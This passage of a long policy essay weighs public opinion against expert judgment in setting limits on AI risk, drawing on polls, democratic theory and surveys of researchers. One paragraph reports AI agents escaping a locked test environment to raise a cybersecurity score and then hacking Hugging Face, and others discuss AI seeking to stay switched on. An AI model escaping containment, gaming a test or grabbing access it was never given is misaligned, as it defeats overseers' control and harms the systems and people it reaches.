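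The companies' published safety frameworks show no sign that the public was consulted on how much risk to tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 companies that had published a framework against 65 criteria, including whether a company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Eleven companies scored 0% on that criterion. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework mentions high-quality research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which is public consultation.

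The reviewers looked only at the frameworks, so they would have missed any public consultation that a company didn't mention there. They work for SaferAI, a group that presses companies to manage risk better and that helped one of the 12, G42, write its framework. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Even so, a company that had asked the public how much risk to accept would have had good reason to mention it in a document about acceptable risk.

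The frameworks still contain value judgments. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For deliberate misuse, xAI's limit is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable. Companies more often set "capability thresholds", levels of AI ability at which they promise extra precautions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company would accept a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, a 5% chance or neither.

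Some of the limits depend on what competitors do. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. That may be sensible for a single company, but if several reason this way, the total risk could rise without any of them deciding that the higher level was acceptable. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, so the state would be enforcing a level of risk that they chose. It is unclear what would count as a violation.

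Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues don't think companies alone should decide how much risk is acceptable. The statement that they should received the lowest average score of all 98 in the survey.

| Who should set limits for advanced AI | Average agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
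| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of many stakeholders | +1.08 |

The experts also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54). But they rated the public lowest of six groups that might give advice (0.66), below AI companies (1.12) and academic institutions (1.43). Some experts doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask a random voter which test would reveal a dangerous ability, but a weaker reason not to ask how much danger the benefits are worth, since the experts have no special training in that either.

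"Stakeholders" and "the public" are also different groups. Raman and colleagues recommend that many stakeholders deliberate on the limits, and they held a workshop and a roundtable on their own proposals with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. The researchers who ran the expert survey also held an online consultation open to anyone willing to sign in and write comments. It attracted 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. An open invitation mostly reaches people who already follow the subject, so its results are weak evidence of what everyone else would tolerate.

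Eom and colleagues found a split of 57% for science and 42% for public values, which suggests that Americans want both expertise and values to matter. But their question made respondents divide a fixed amount of attention between the two, so anyone who wanted more about science had to ask for less about values. The question was also about what the debate should cover, and someone could want a debate mostly about science and still want voters to decide how much risk to accept. Ana, Ben and Cara would need to debate both, because only evidence can correct Cara's belief about the risk, but it won't make Ben agree with Ana.

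## Which questions belong to the public and which to experts

One way to combine expertise with public values is to let citizens choose the goals of AI policy and experts design the means of achieving them. For example, a majority would decide that AI must stay under human control, and engineers and lawyers would work out how to keep it there.

Under this proposal, officials could take polls seriously without letting respondents write the laws. But it works only if someone can separate goals from the means of achieving them, and if citizens can find out whether the experts are doing what the public asked.

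### The shoe and the shoemaker

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that the person wearing a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if a shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Dewey valued voting partly because it forces a discussion that reveals people's troubles. He argued that experts who never heard from everyone else would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve and develop private interests.

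Dewey gave experts a smaller role in choosing remedies than the remark seems to suggest. He thought their skill lay in discovering facts, not in framing policies. In his view, other people don't need to be able to do the research, but they must be able to judge what it means for their common concerns. He also wanted governments to treat policies as hypotheses and revise them after seeing the results.

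People can judge some of AI's harms from experience better than others. A truck driver who loses work to self-driving trucks knows firsthand what the harm is. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the public depends on experts even to learn what harm one might do. Revising a policy after seeing its results also doesn't help if the result is extinction.

Dewey was partly answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that the public could even set goals. Lippmann compared the public to a theatregoer who arrives during the third act and sees just enough to pick a hero and a villain. He argued that people want different things, so officials have no common purpose to carry out. He thought the public should step in only when a dispute becomes a crisis, and should then look for simple signs of which side is willing to follow a workable rule.

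On Lippmann's view, a majority shouldn't try to say how safe AI ought to be, but it could support a company that admits inspectors over one that refuses. This requires very little of voters. However, a public that waits for a crisis may be too late to influence irreversible decisions.

### Giving directions and checking the route

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives citizens a larger role. In a theory he first set out in the 1990s and summarises in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), citizens choose society's aims and decide how to trade them off when they conflict. Politicians, officials and experts then pursue those aims as faithfully as they can.

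His argument depends on equality as well as competence. Some people may be wiser than others about what a society should aim for, but there is no test of moral wisdom that everyone accepts. A government that gave extra power to the supposedly wise would be publicly favouring their interests. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, still limits the majority's choice by ruling out aims that conflict with democracy or basic liberal rights.

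According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical account of the theory, Christiano thinks voters can choose society's aims but don't know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist. This is awkward because candidates in real elections combine aims with the means of achieving them, so voters can't easily choose only the aims. Pollsters can at least ask about aims separately.

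In Christiano's original theory, citizens didn't need to know whether anyone was pursuing their aims. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that this was a mistake. Citizens who don't know this have little control over policy, like a passenger who gives a taxi driver an address but can't look out of the window.

Citizens can't repeat the experts' work, so Christiano relies on solidarity, overlapping knowledge, competition and sanctions. In AI policy, union members might trust their union's economist, who shares their aims. A regulator's computer scientist may know enough to spot a bad safety test without being able to build a model. Rival parties' advisers have reason to expose each other's mistakes, and experts who mislead people can lose their jobs. Christiano expects these checks to set off "alarm bells" when a party relies on science that other scientists consider seriously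 deficient.

He points out that people constantly depend on other people's knowledge, and that most successfully use machines they can't explain. He also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright's finding that Black and poor white southerners regained public resources, including those for education, soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 protected their right to vote. This suggests that people can use political power to advance their interests without doing well on political quizzes. But those voters knew from experience what they lacked, and it is less clear that voters would do as well with an unfamiliar danger.

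The alarm bells may also work badly for AI. Companies keep much of the evidence about their models private, so outside scientists may not be able to tell when a safety claim is deficient. AI researchers also disagree about some of the most important risks, and Christiano admits that citizens can't judge many disputes between experts.

### What a majority can settle about AI

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, the campaign group that polled Californians on SB 1047, asked 1,007 likely voters about several of these questions. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. The percentages below come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full question wording.

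| Question | Survey result | What a majority can reasonably settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | 84% agree that losing control is a serious risk and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it; 7% disagree | That human control is an important goal | How likely a loss of control is, and how to prevent it |
| Slowing development | 63% prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation; 17% prefer no regulation | Whether to give up some speed for safety | Which work to delay, and for how long |
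| A guaranteed off switch | 86% agree; 6% disagree | That somebody must be able to stop a dangerous system | How to stop it, and whether anyone can guarantee success |
| Independent testing | 65% prefer required government review; 22% prefer voluntary review | That companies may not opt out | Which tests to use, and what counts as passing |
| Company liability | No direct question | Who ought to bear the cost of harm | Which legal rule would make companies more careful |
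| A computing-power threshold | No question | Whether to spare smaller developers | The number |

The off switch had the most support, but the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question "did not specify a mechanism". An off switch could mean that regulators control access to the chips powerful models need, that a company cuts off access to a model, or that someone disconnects a data centre's power. A majority can tell engineers to aim for guaranteed shutdown, but the engineers may not be able to achieve it, because researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an open problem.

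If engineers could offer only a switch that works 99% of the time, officials would need to know whether the public would accept it or rather go without the system. The closest evidence is that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The public can reasonably choose to put the burden of proof on companies in this way, but experts would still have to decide what counts as "smarter" and what would demonstrate control.

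Support for slowing development depended heavily on the alternative. Respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to a ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could quote the first result as support for a ban, and a company could quote the second as opposition to one. The results make more sense as a ranking, with safety measures first, a ban second and no regulation last.

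The institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording doesn't support this. One question mentioned preventing bioweapons but not slower innovation or higher costs, and respondents preferred safety measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Three other questions included arguments for and against government testing or review, and 59% to 71% of respondents supported those proposals. The proposals differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a majority still wanted oversight after reading arguments against it.

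The survey provides little evidence about public views on liability, because its "no regulation" option also put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, and people could reject that package without wanting companies to pay. Toscano and Stone found that voters wanted major fines for some harms more than others, which is better evidence that people can judge blame. Whether a company should pay even when it took reasonable care depends partly on how the rule would change its behaviour, which lawyers and economists are better placed to predict.

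A computing-power threshold is closer to the instrument end. It applies rules only to models whose training took more than a certain number of calculations, which the European Union's 2024 AI Act set at 10²⁵. Whether that is better than 10²⁶ depends on what models trained with each amount of computing power can do, and this changes as developers learn to get more from the same amount. A poll on the number would probably collect answers from people who have no real opinion about it.

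Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide a better test of whether people hold firmer views on goals than on how to achieve them. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to keep people safe or to promote innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally.

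People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on who should regulate and at what level. It understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time. This clear majority was still much smaller than the majorities that agreed with the institute's unopposed statements about control. In China, the preference for safety was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

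The order of the topics affected views on who should regulate. The preference for governments over firms was three or four points stronger on the second and third topics than on the first, a difference about as large as the average preference itself. The preference for safety barely changed. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly also preferred government rules more strongly than everyone else did, but had similar views on safety. The quiz was short and the comparison exploratory, but the results fit the idea that missing facts matter more when people judge policy instruments than when they judge goals.

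### Moral choices inside technical ones

Even choosing a computing-power threshold for AI rules involves the same kind of value judgment as deciding whether to count borderline tumours. A low threshold burdens developers of harmless models, and a high one exempts more of the dangerous models from the rules.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether decisions as complex as those about nuclear weapons call for "guardianship", or rule by a highly qualified minority. Guardians would need to know how to achieve the public good, have the moral understanding to recognise it, and be willing to pursue it. Weapons experts can claim to surpass other people only in technical knowledge. Deciding whether to aim missiles at cities or at military bases, for instance, also requires a moral judgment about killing civilians.

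Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes Kennette Benedict, who draws on Dahl to argue that leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to leaders and officials conflicts with political equality. Dahl's argument is also a problem for the idea that the public should choose the goals and experts should choose the instruments. If important technical choices contain moral ones, citizens who choose only the goals hand over many moral decisions without noticing.

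But the public can't simply take over the technical work. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which Dahl wrote that democratic processes did not work effectively in atomic energy policy.

Experts could offer several options and explain the drawbacks of each. Suppose one threshold for computing power would cover five companies and miss one dangerous model in ten, while another would cover 50 companies and miss one in 100. Legislators or a panel of citizens could choose between them without knowing how to measure computing power.

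Whoever writes the options would still have a lot of influence. In the institute's survey, 57% preferred a ban on new data centres in their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and protections for workers. Citizens therefore need a way to add an option, or at least to hear from experts who would have written a different list.

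A national majority may also be the wrong group to make some decisions. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because people elsewhere would suffer from their use and have no vote. An AI catastrophe would also harm people elsewhere who had no vote. If Americans accepted a risk for themselves, that wouldn't show that Brazilians had accepted it.

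### When "safety" is too vague

A goal can also be too vague to guide anyone. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose "people's safety against AI harms", which could mean protection from biological weapons, fraud or unemployment. An agency given only that goal could approve almost every model, or almost none, and claim to be following the public's wishes. This is why Christiano requires aims to be reasonably determinate and asks citizens to settle the trade-offs between them.

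Neither the institute's survey nor Quinnipiac's asked people to rank safety against staying ahead of rival countries. In the institute's survey, 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate. Since 82% opposed building smarter-than-human AI before companies could control it, at least 53% must have held both views if everyone answered both questions (71 + 82 − 100). The two views conflict only when a rival country is about to build such a system first.

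Even a vague goal can rule out some policies. For example, letting companies release systems that nobody could shut down would be hard to reconcile with keeping AI under human control. Pollsters can also make a goal more precise by asking people to choose between things they want, as in the Australian survey's question about delay.

### Experts who work for the industry

Christiano's theory depends on experts who faithfully pursue the public's aims, but many AI experts work for companies that the rules would restrain. Aaronson and Moreno write in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that officials who struggle to understand AI tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed it or invested in it. In the institute's survey, 62% wanted government to lead on safety standards and 24% wanted companies to. Putting government in charge won't help much if officials rely on the same experts.

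Experts may also have different goals than other people do, even without a financial interest. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs with respondents who had none of these characteristics. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. These respondents weren't necessarily AI experts, but if experts resemble them, experts would probably set different goals than the public would.

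Holst and Molander treat reliance on experts as a problem of institutional design. Governments can't do without experts, so they need ways to ensure that the experts are competent and use their knowledge properly. They could make advisers disclose who pays them, or require a second review by people with no ties to the AI company being evaluated. A majority of non-experts can reasonably insist on such rules, because they don't need to understand a safety test to see why a company shouldn't choose its own examiner.

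Aaronson and Moreno found that inviting public comments did little to provide another check in the three countries they compared. The United States received 326 comments in 2024 on whether developers should release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Colombia received 73 on its AI roadmap, and Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI in 2023. Aaronson and Moreno judged none of the governments truly responsive. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, without marking what had changed.

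The verdict on Australia seems harsh, since its government linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group. Governments that followed the comments would not necessarily have been following the public either. In Colombia, for example, more than half of the responses came from academics.

The American consultation also asked the public the wrong kind of question. Its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which seemed to confuse some commenters. It could instead have asked about goals, such as how much openness people would give up to keep dangerous models away from criminals. Officials could then have explained how the answers affected their choice of rules.

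### Before and after an emergency

The public's role can also depend on when a decision has to be made. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to stating a society's values and how much risk it will bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could limit their powers in advance and review their conduct afterwards.

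An assembly could decide in advance who may order the shutdown of a model, how long the shutdown may last without a court's approval, and what should happen to hospitals that depend on the model. These rules would be needed in an emergency, such as a model attacking a power grid at night, when there would be no time for the assembly to meet. A review afterward could give citizens some of the confidence that Christiano's original theory left out.

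Xiyue argues for this but does not test how it would work. Limits that an assembly sets in advance may not fit an unforeseen emergency, and an official might have a good reason to break one. Reviewers would also need experts to explain whether a different response would have worked, and records that a company or agency might prefer to withhold, so the assembly would need a legal right to see the evidence.

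One of Xiyue's own examples doesn't fit the division between goals and instruments. The government had already chosen an emissions target for the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, and the members designed the instruments, in the form of concrete policy proposals. They had months to hear from experts and discuss the options, while people answering a poll usually have a few minutes. The public may therefore be able to make more of the decisions about instruments sensibly when it gets more time and help.

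## Whom to believe when AI researchers disagree

Deferring to experts is natural advice for people who know little about a subject, and it works for solar eclipses because astronomers agree on the dates. AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe, so the public would first have to choose which of them to defer to. Cara, who put that risk at 20% when it was really 2%, could have corrected her mistake by asking an expert, but only one whose own estimate was close to 2%.

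*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton says 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio says 20%, and Yann LeCun says less than 0.01%. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are at least a thousand times LeCun's. Differing definitions are unlikely to explain so large a gap, though some people on the list mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human power.

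### How far apart researchers are

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 5% median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment comes from this survey, but between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but a study published in November 2026 still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark.

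Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, and he thinks almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies less to the question for which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the 5% median, because that question refers to "future AI advances" without specifying how capable the AI will be.

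Dietterich also doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and he seems to be right. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. The group cites this as evidence that activists didn't inflate the result, but it also supports Dietterich's doubt. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence that the risk is about 5%.

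Newer surveys cover other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's answers from May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk, and the University of Queensland (2026) summarises their forecasts.

| Survey | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
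| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
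| University of Queensland | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, within five years and without action to reduce the risk | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Headlines could describe all four outcomes as an AI catastrophe, so experts can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. They may also disagree about the speed of progress, not its dangers. The institute's median forecast rises from 2% to 10% when experts assume rapid rather than slow progress.

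Even so, the experts have different priorities. No single risk was in the top three for more than 27% of the 272 experts. In the survey Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and another 4% named alignment and control. But the researchers weren't united around some other danger, since the most common answer, malicious use, reached only 11%.

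### Arguments and head counts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that someone who can't judge a subject directly might use to decide reasonably which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers similar tests that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can use. She applies them to climate change and finds that they clearly favour the scientists who say humans are warming the planet.

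Goldman thinks laypeople can rarely check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Anderson gives the example of an evolution denier who says there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

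This test would rule out a campaigner or an executive who keeps repeating a slogan, but it doesn't separate the two camps in AI. Grace has replied to the survey's critics at length and has also written up the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Dietterich gives reasons for his objections and says what research he would prefer. A layperson who follows their argument will still need to know whether future AI systems would resist control.

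Counting experts can also mislead, because some may only be repeating others. Goldman explains this with probabilities. Suppose an expert would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1 that the danger is real after one warning. A second warning from an equally reliable expert who worked independently raises the odds to 16 to 1. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

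Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower who chose a leader carefully might add some evidence through that choice. But copying makes a head count less informative than it looks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 extinction question. These models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions.

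The same caution applies to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Colleagues influence one another, but the signers came from rival companies and many had probably seen how advanced models behave, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a petition from people outside the field.

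However, they agreed on a modest request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

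### Credentials in which field

Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople up to leaders of a field who have won major prizes. On climate change, agreement grows with expertise and reaches 97% among climatologists who actively publish on the subject. In AI, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all belong on the top step, so comparing their credentials can't settle their dispute.

People may also judge credentials by whether they like the conclusion. Anderson describes an experiment in which people saw photographs and impressive qualifications of supposed climate authors. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian, communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, but only 23% of people with hierarchical, individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them.

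It is also unclear which credentials matter. Building AI models and studying how they might escape control are different specialities. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether people who know the first also know the second. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet few knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, but the tables suggest that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

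The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research.

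This looks like a much weaker version of the pattern in climate science. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking catastrophic risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The worry may also have come before the knowledge, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study how it might go wrong. About one in ten people who received the survey answered it, and Field recruited some respondents through a fellowship in AI safety. Reading a short passage about AI risk changed the experts' views very little.

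The 78% is also less of a consensus than it sounds. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They could think, without contradiction, that the risk deserves some researchers' attention and that other people exaggerate it.

Credentials can help the public ignore people with no relevant training, but they don't show which of the remaining experts to believe. A layperson has some reason to discount both a machine-learning engineer who has never read the arguments about control and a safety theorist who knows little about how engineers build models. Field found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

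### Who gains from a warning

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show why interests matter. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI should be more credible when it comes from someone who profits from AI.

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had decided to leave the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

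Supporting a joint slowdown was less of a sacrifice for the executives than it might seem. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but if all the leading companies slow down together, each can keep its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Executives could therefore favour a joint slowdown because they fear catastrophe, because they want to protect their lead, or both. Coxon gave up a career in the industry, which is harder to explain by self-interest, but that is one person's judgment.

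Not everyone in the field agreed with the warnings. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some technology leaders rejected the idea that their companies needed outside help to ensure safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has a less obvious financial motive. He took part in Grace's survey and later regretted it, telling Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" and drew attention away from more urgent harms. However, he was criticising the evidence for a high risk, and a lack of good evidence doesn't show that the risk is low.

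Worried researchers have interests too. AI Impacts has taken money from effective altruist donors, some of whom have also funded campaigns about AI's dangers. The group replies that it has little reason to please anyone because such funding is easy to find, and that it spends about $100,000 paying respondents so that its survey doesn't attract only people who are already concerned. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging the survey. But laypeople who discount every expert with a stake in the answer will have few left, and those few won't all agree.

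### What track records can show

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of whom to believe. Most people can't calculate when the next eclipse will be, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer was right. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it happened, so laypeople can only look at how well the same experts predicted smaller things.

AI researchers' forecasts of progress have not been very stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2022 their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. Asking about the "full automation of labor" instead of machines that match humans at most jobs moved the median by more than 69 years. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly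 better than novices' or even chance. That seems too sweeping to justify ignoring all experts, but it should make people wary of a precise figure for 2100.

Predictions about how AI systems behave are more useful here. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped a locked testing environment to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Researchers who worry about instrumental convergence had predicted that AI systems would seek access nobody had given them, because access is useful for almost any goal. The incident fits their view better than that of many of Field's less concerned experts, who saw AI as simply a controllable tool.

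The track record is therefore the only one of the five tests that clearly favors the worried camp. The advantage is modest and applies only to whether AI systems will misbehave in this way. Extinction would also require far more capable AI and people who fail to stop it, and the incident is little help in judging how likely that is.

Another approach is to ask "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for AI experts and 35% for the public. Someone who deferred to either group would worry more about such an event than most people do. But superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that were settled within a few years, and people who are good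 at those may not be good at predicting extinction.

### Five experts and three answers

Suppose a layperson trusts all experts equally instead of choosing between them. If five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the mean of their estimates is 13.2% and the median is 5%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.036, which is a probability of about 3.5%.

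Each method has something to recommend it. The mean makes sense if one of the five is right and nobody knows which. The median prevents one extreme answer from dominating. With the geometric mean of odds, if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't true of the mean. The methods also respond very differently when a single expert changes their answer:

| Experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
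|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Highest estimate rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Lowest estimate falls to 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |

The choice of method can reverse a decision, as with the median and mean of the 2023 survey. Ana would accept a risk of up to 4.8%, so she would go ahead if she combined the experts' odds but stop if she used their mean or median. She could defer completely to all five experts and still not know what to do. The experts couldn't settle it by voting on a method either, because each of them could see which method favoured their own view.

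### Acting without an agreed number

Under a precautionary approach, if serious experts think there is a substantial risk of catastrophe, governments should restrain AI until someone shows that those experts are wrong. But this gives the most influence to whoever gives the highest estimate of the risk. A single expert who said 99% could justify almost any restriction. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when someone dies of a disease that AI might have cured.

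Precaution is a much stronger argument for measures that have few drawbacks than for stopping AI development altogether. The tools that the employees asked for would not commit anyone to slowing down, and someone who believes the 1% estimate could want them for the same reason that people buy fire extinguishers.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts agree. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but a government that waits for agreement is still allowing companies to build more powerful systems. As AI Impacts argues, policy decisions depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them.

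Waiting for researchers to agree also rewards people who prolong the dispute. Anderson describes how fossil fuel industries funded climate denial, and cites a study in which nearly 60% of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether climate change was happening or what caused it. The figure was 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. If nobody could regulate AI until researchers agreed, a company could block regulation just by keeping a few of them disagreeing.

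Another response is to treat disagreement among experts as a reason to let the public choose. A patient whose doctors disagree about an operation still decides whether to have it, because the patient lives with the result. By the same reasoning, if experts can't agree whether the risk from AI is 1% or 10%, the people exposed to it should have a say in whether to take it.

But a patient doesn't learn any medicine when doctors disagree, and a vote among patients wouldn't show which doctor was right. The public might believe whichever expert is more persuasive. A patient also usually decides only for themselves, while a majority that accepts the risk from AI imposes it on everyone who voted against it.

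The argument therefore supports letting the public decide how cautious to be when experts disagree, but not what the risk is. A pollster could give respondents the experts' whole range of estimates, from 0.1% to 50%, instead of a single probability, and ask whether they would go ahead, wait or pay for more research.

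## What representatives owe to voters who know little

Legislators rarely have a poll that detailed. They are more likely to see a single figure, such as the 64% of adults who say AI is developing too fast, and then vote on a bill that few of those adults could describe.

Suppose Dana is a member of Congress, and 65% of voters in her district want AI to slow down while 20% don't. She is considering a bill that would make a company wait 90 days, while outside experts run tests, before training a model much more powerful than its last one. Dana thinks the bill has a loophole, because a company could split one large training run into smaller ones that the bill doesn't cover. Almost nobody in her district has heard of the bill.

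### Burke and the voters of Bristol

Representatives act as delegates when they follow their constituents' wishes, and as trustees when they follow their own judgment of their constituents' interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* links the delegate view most closely with James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution.

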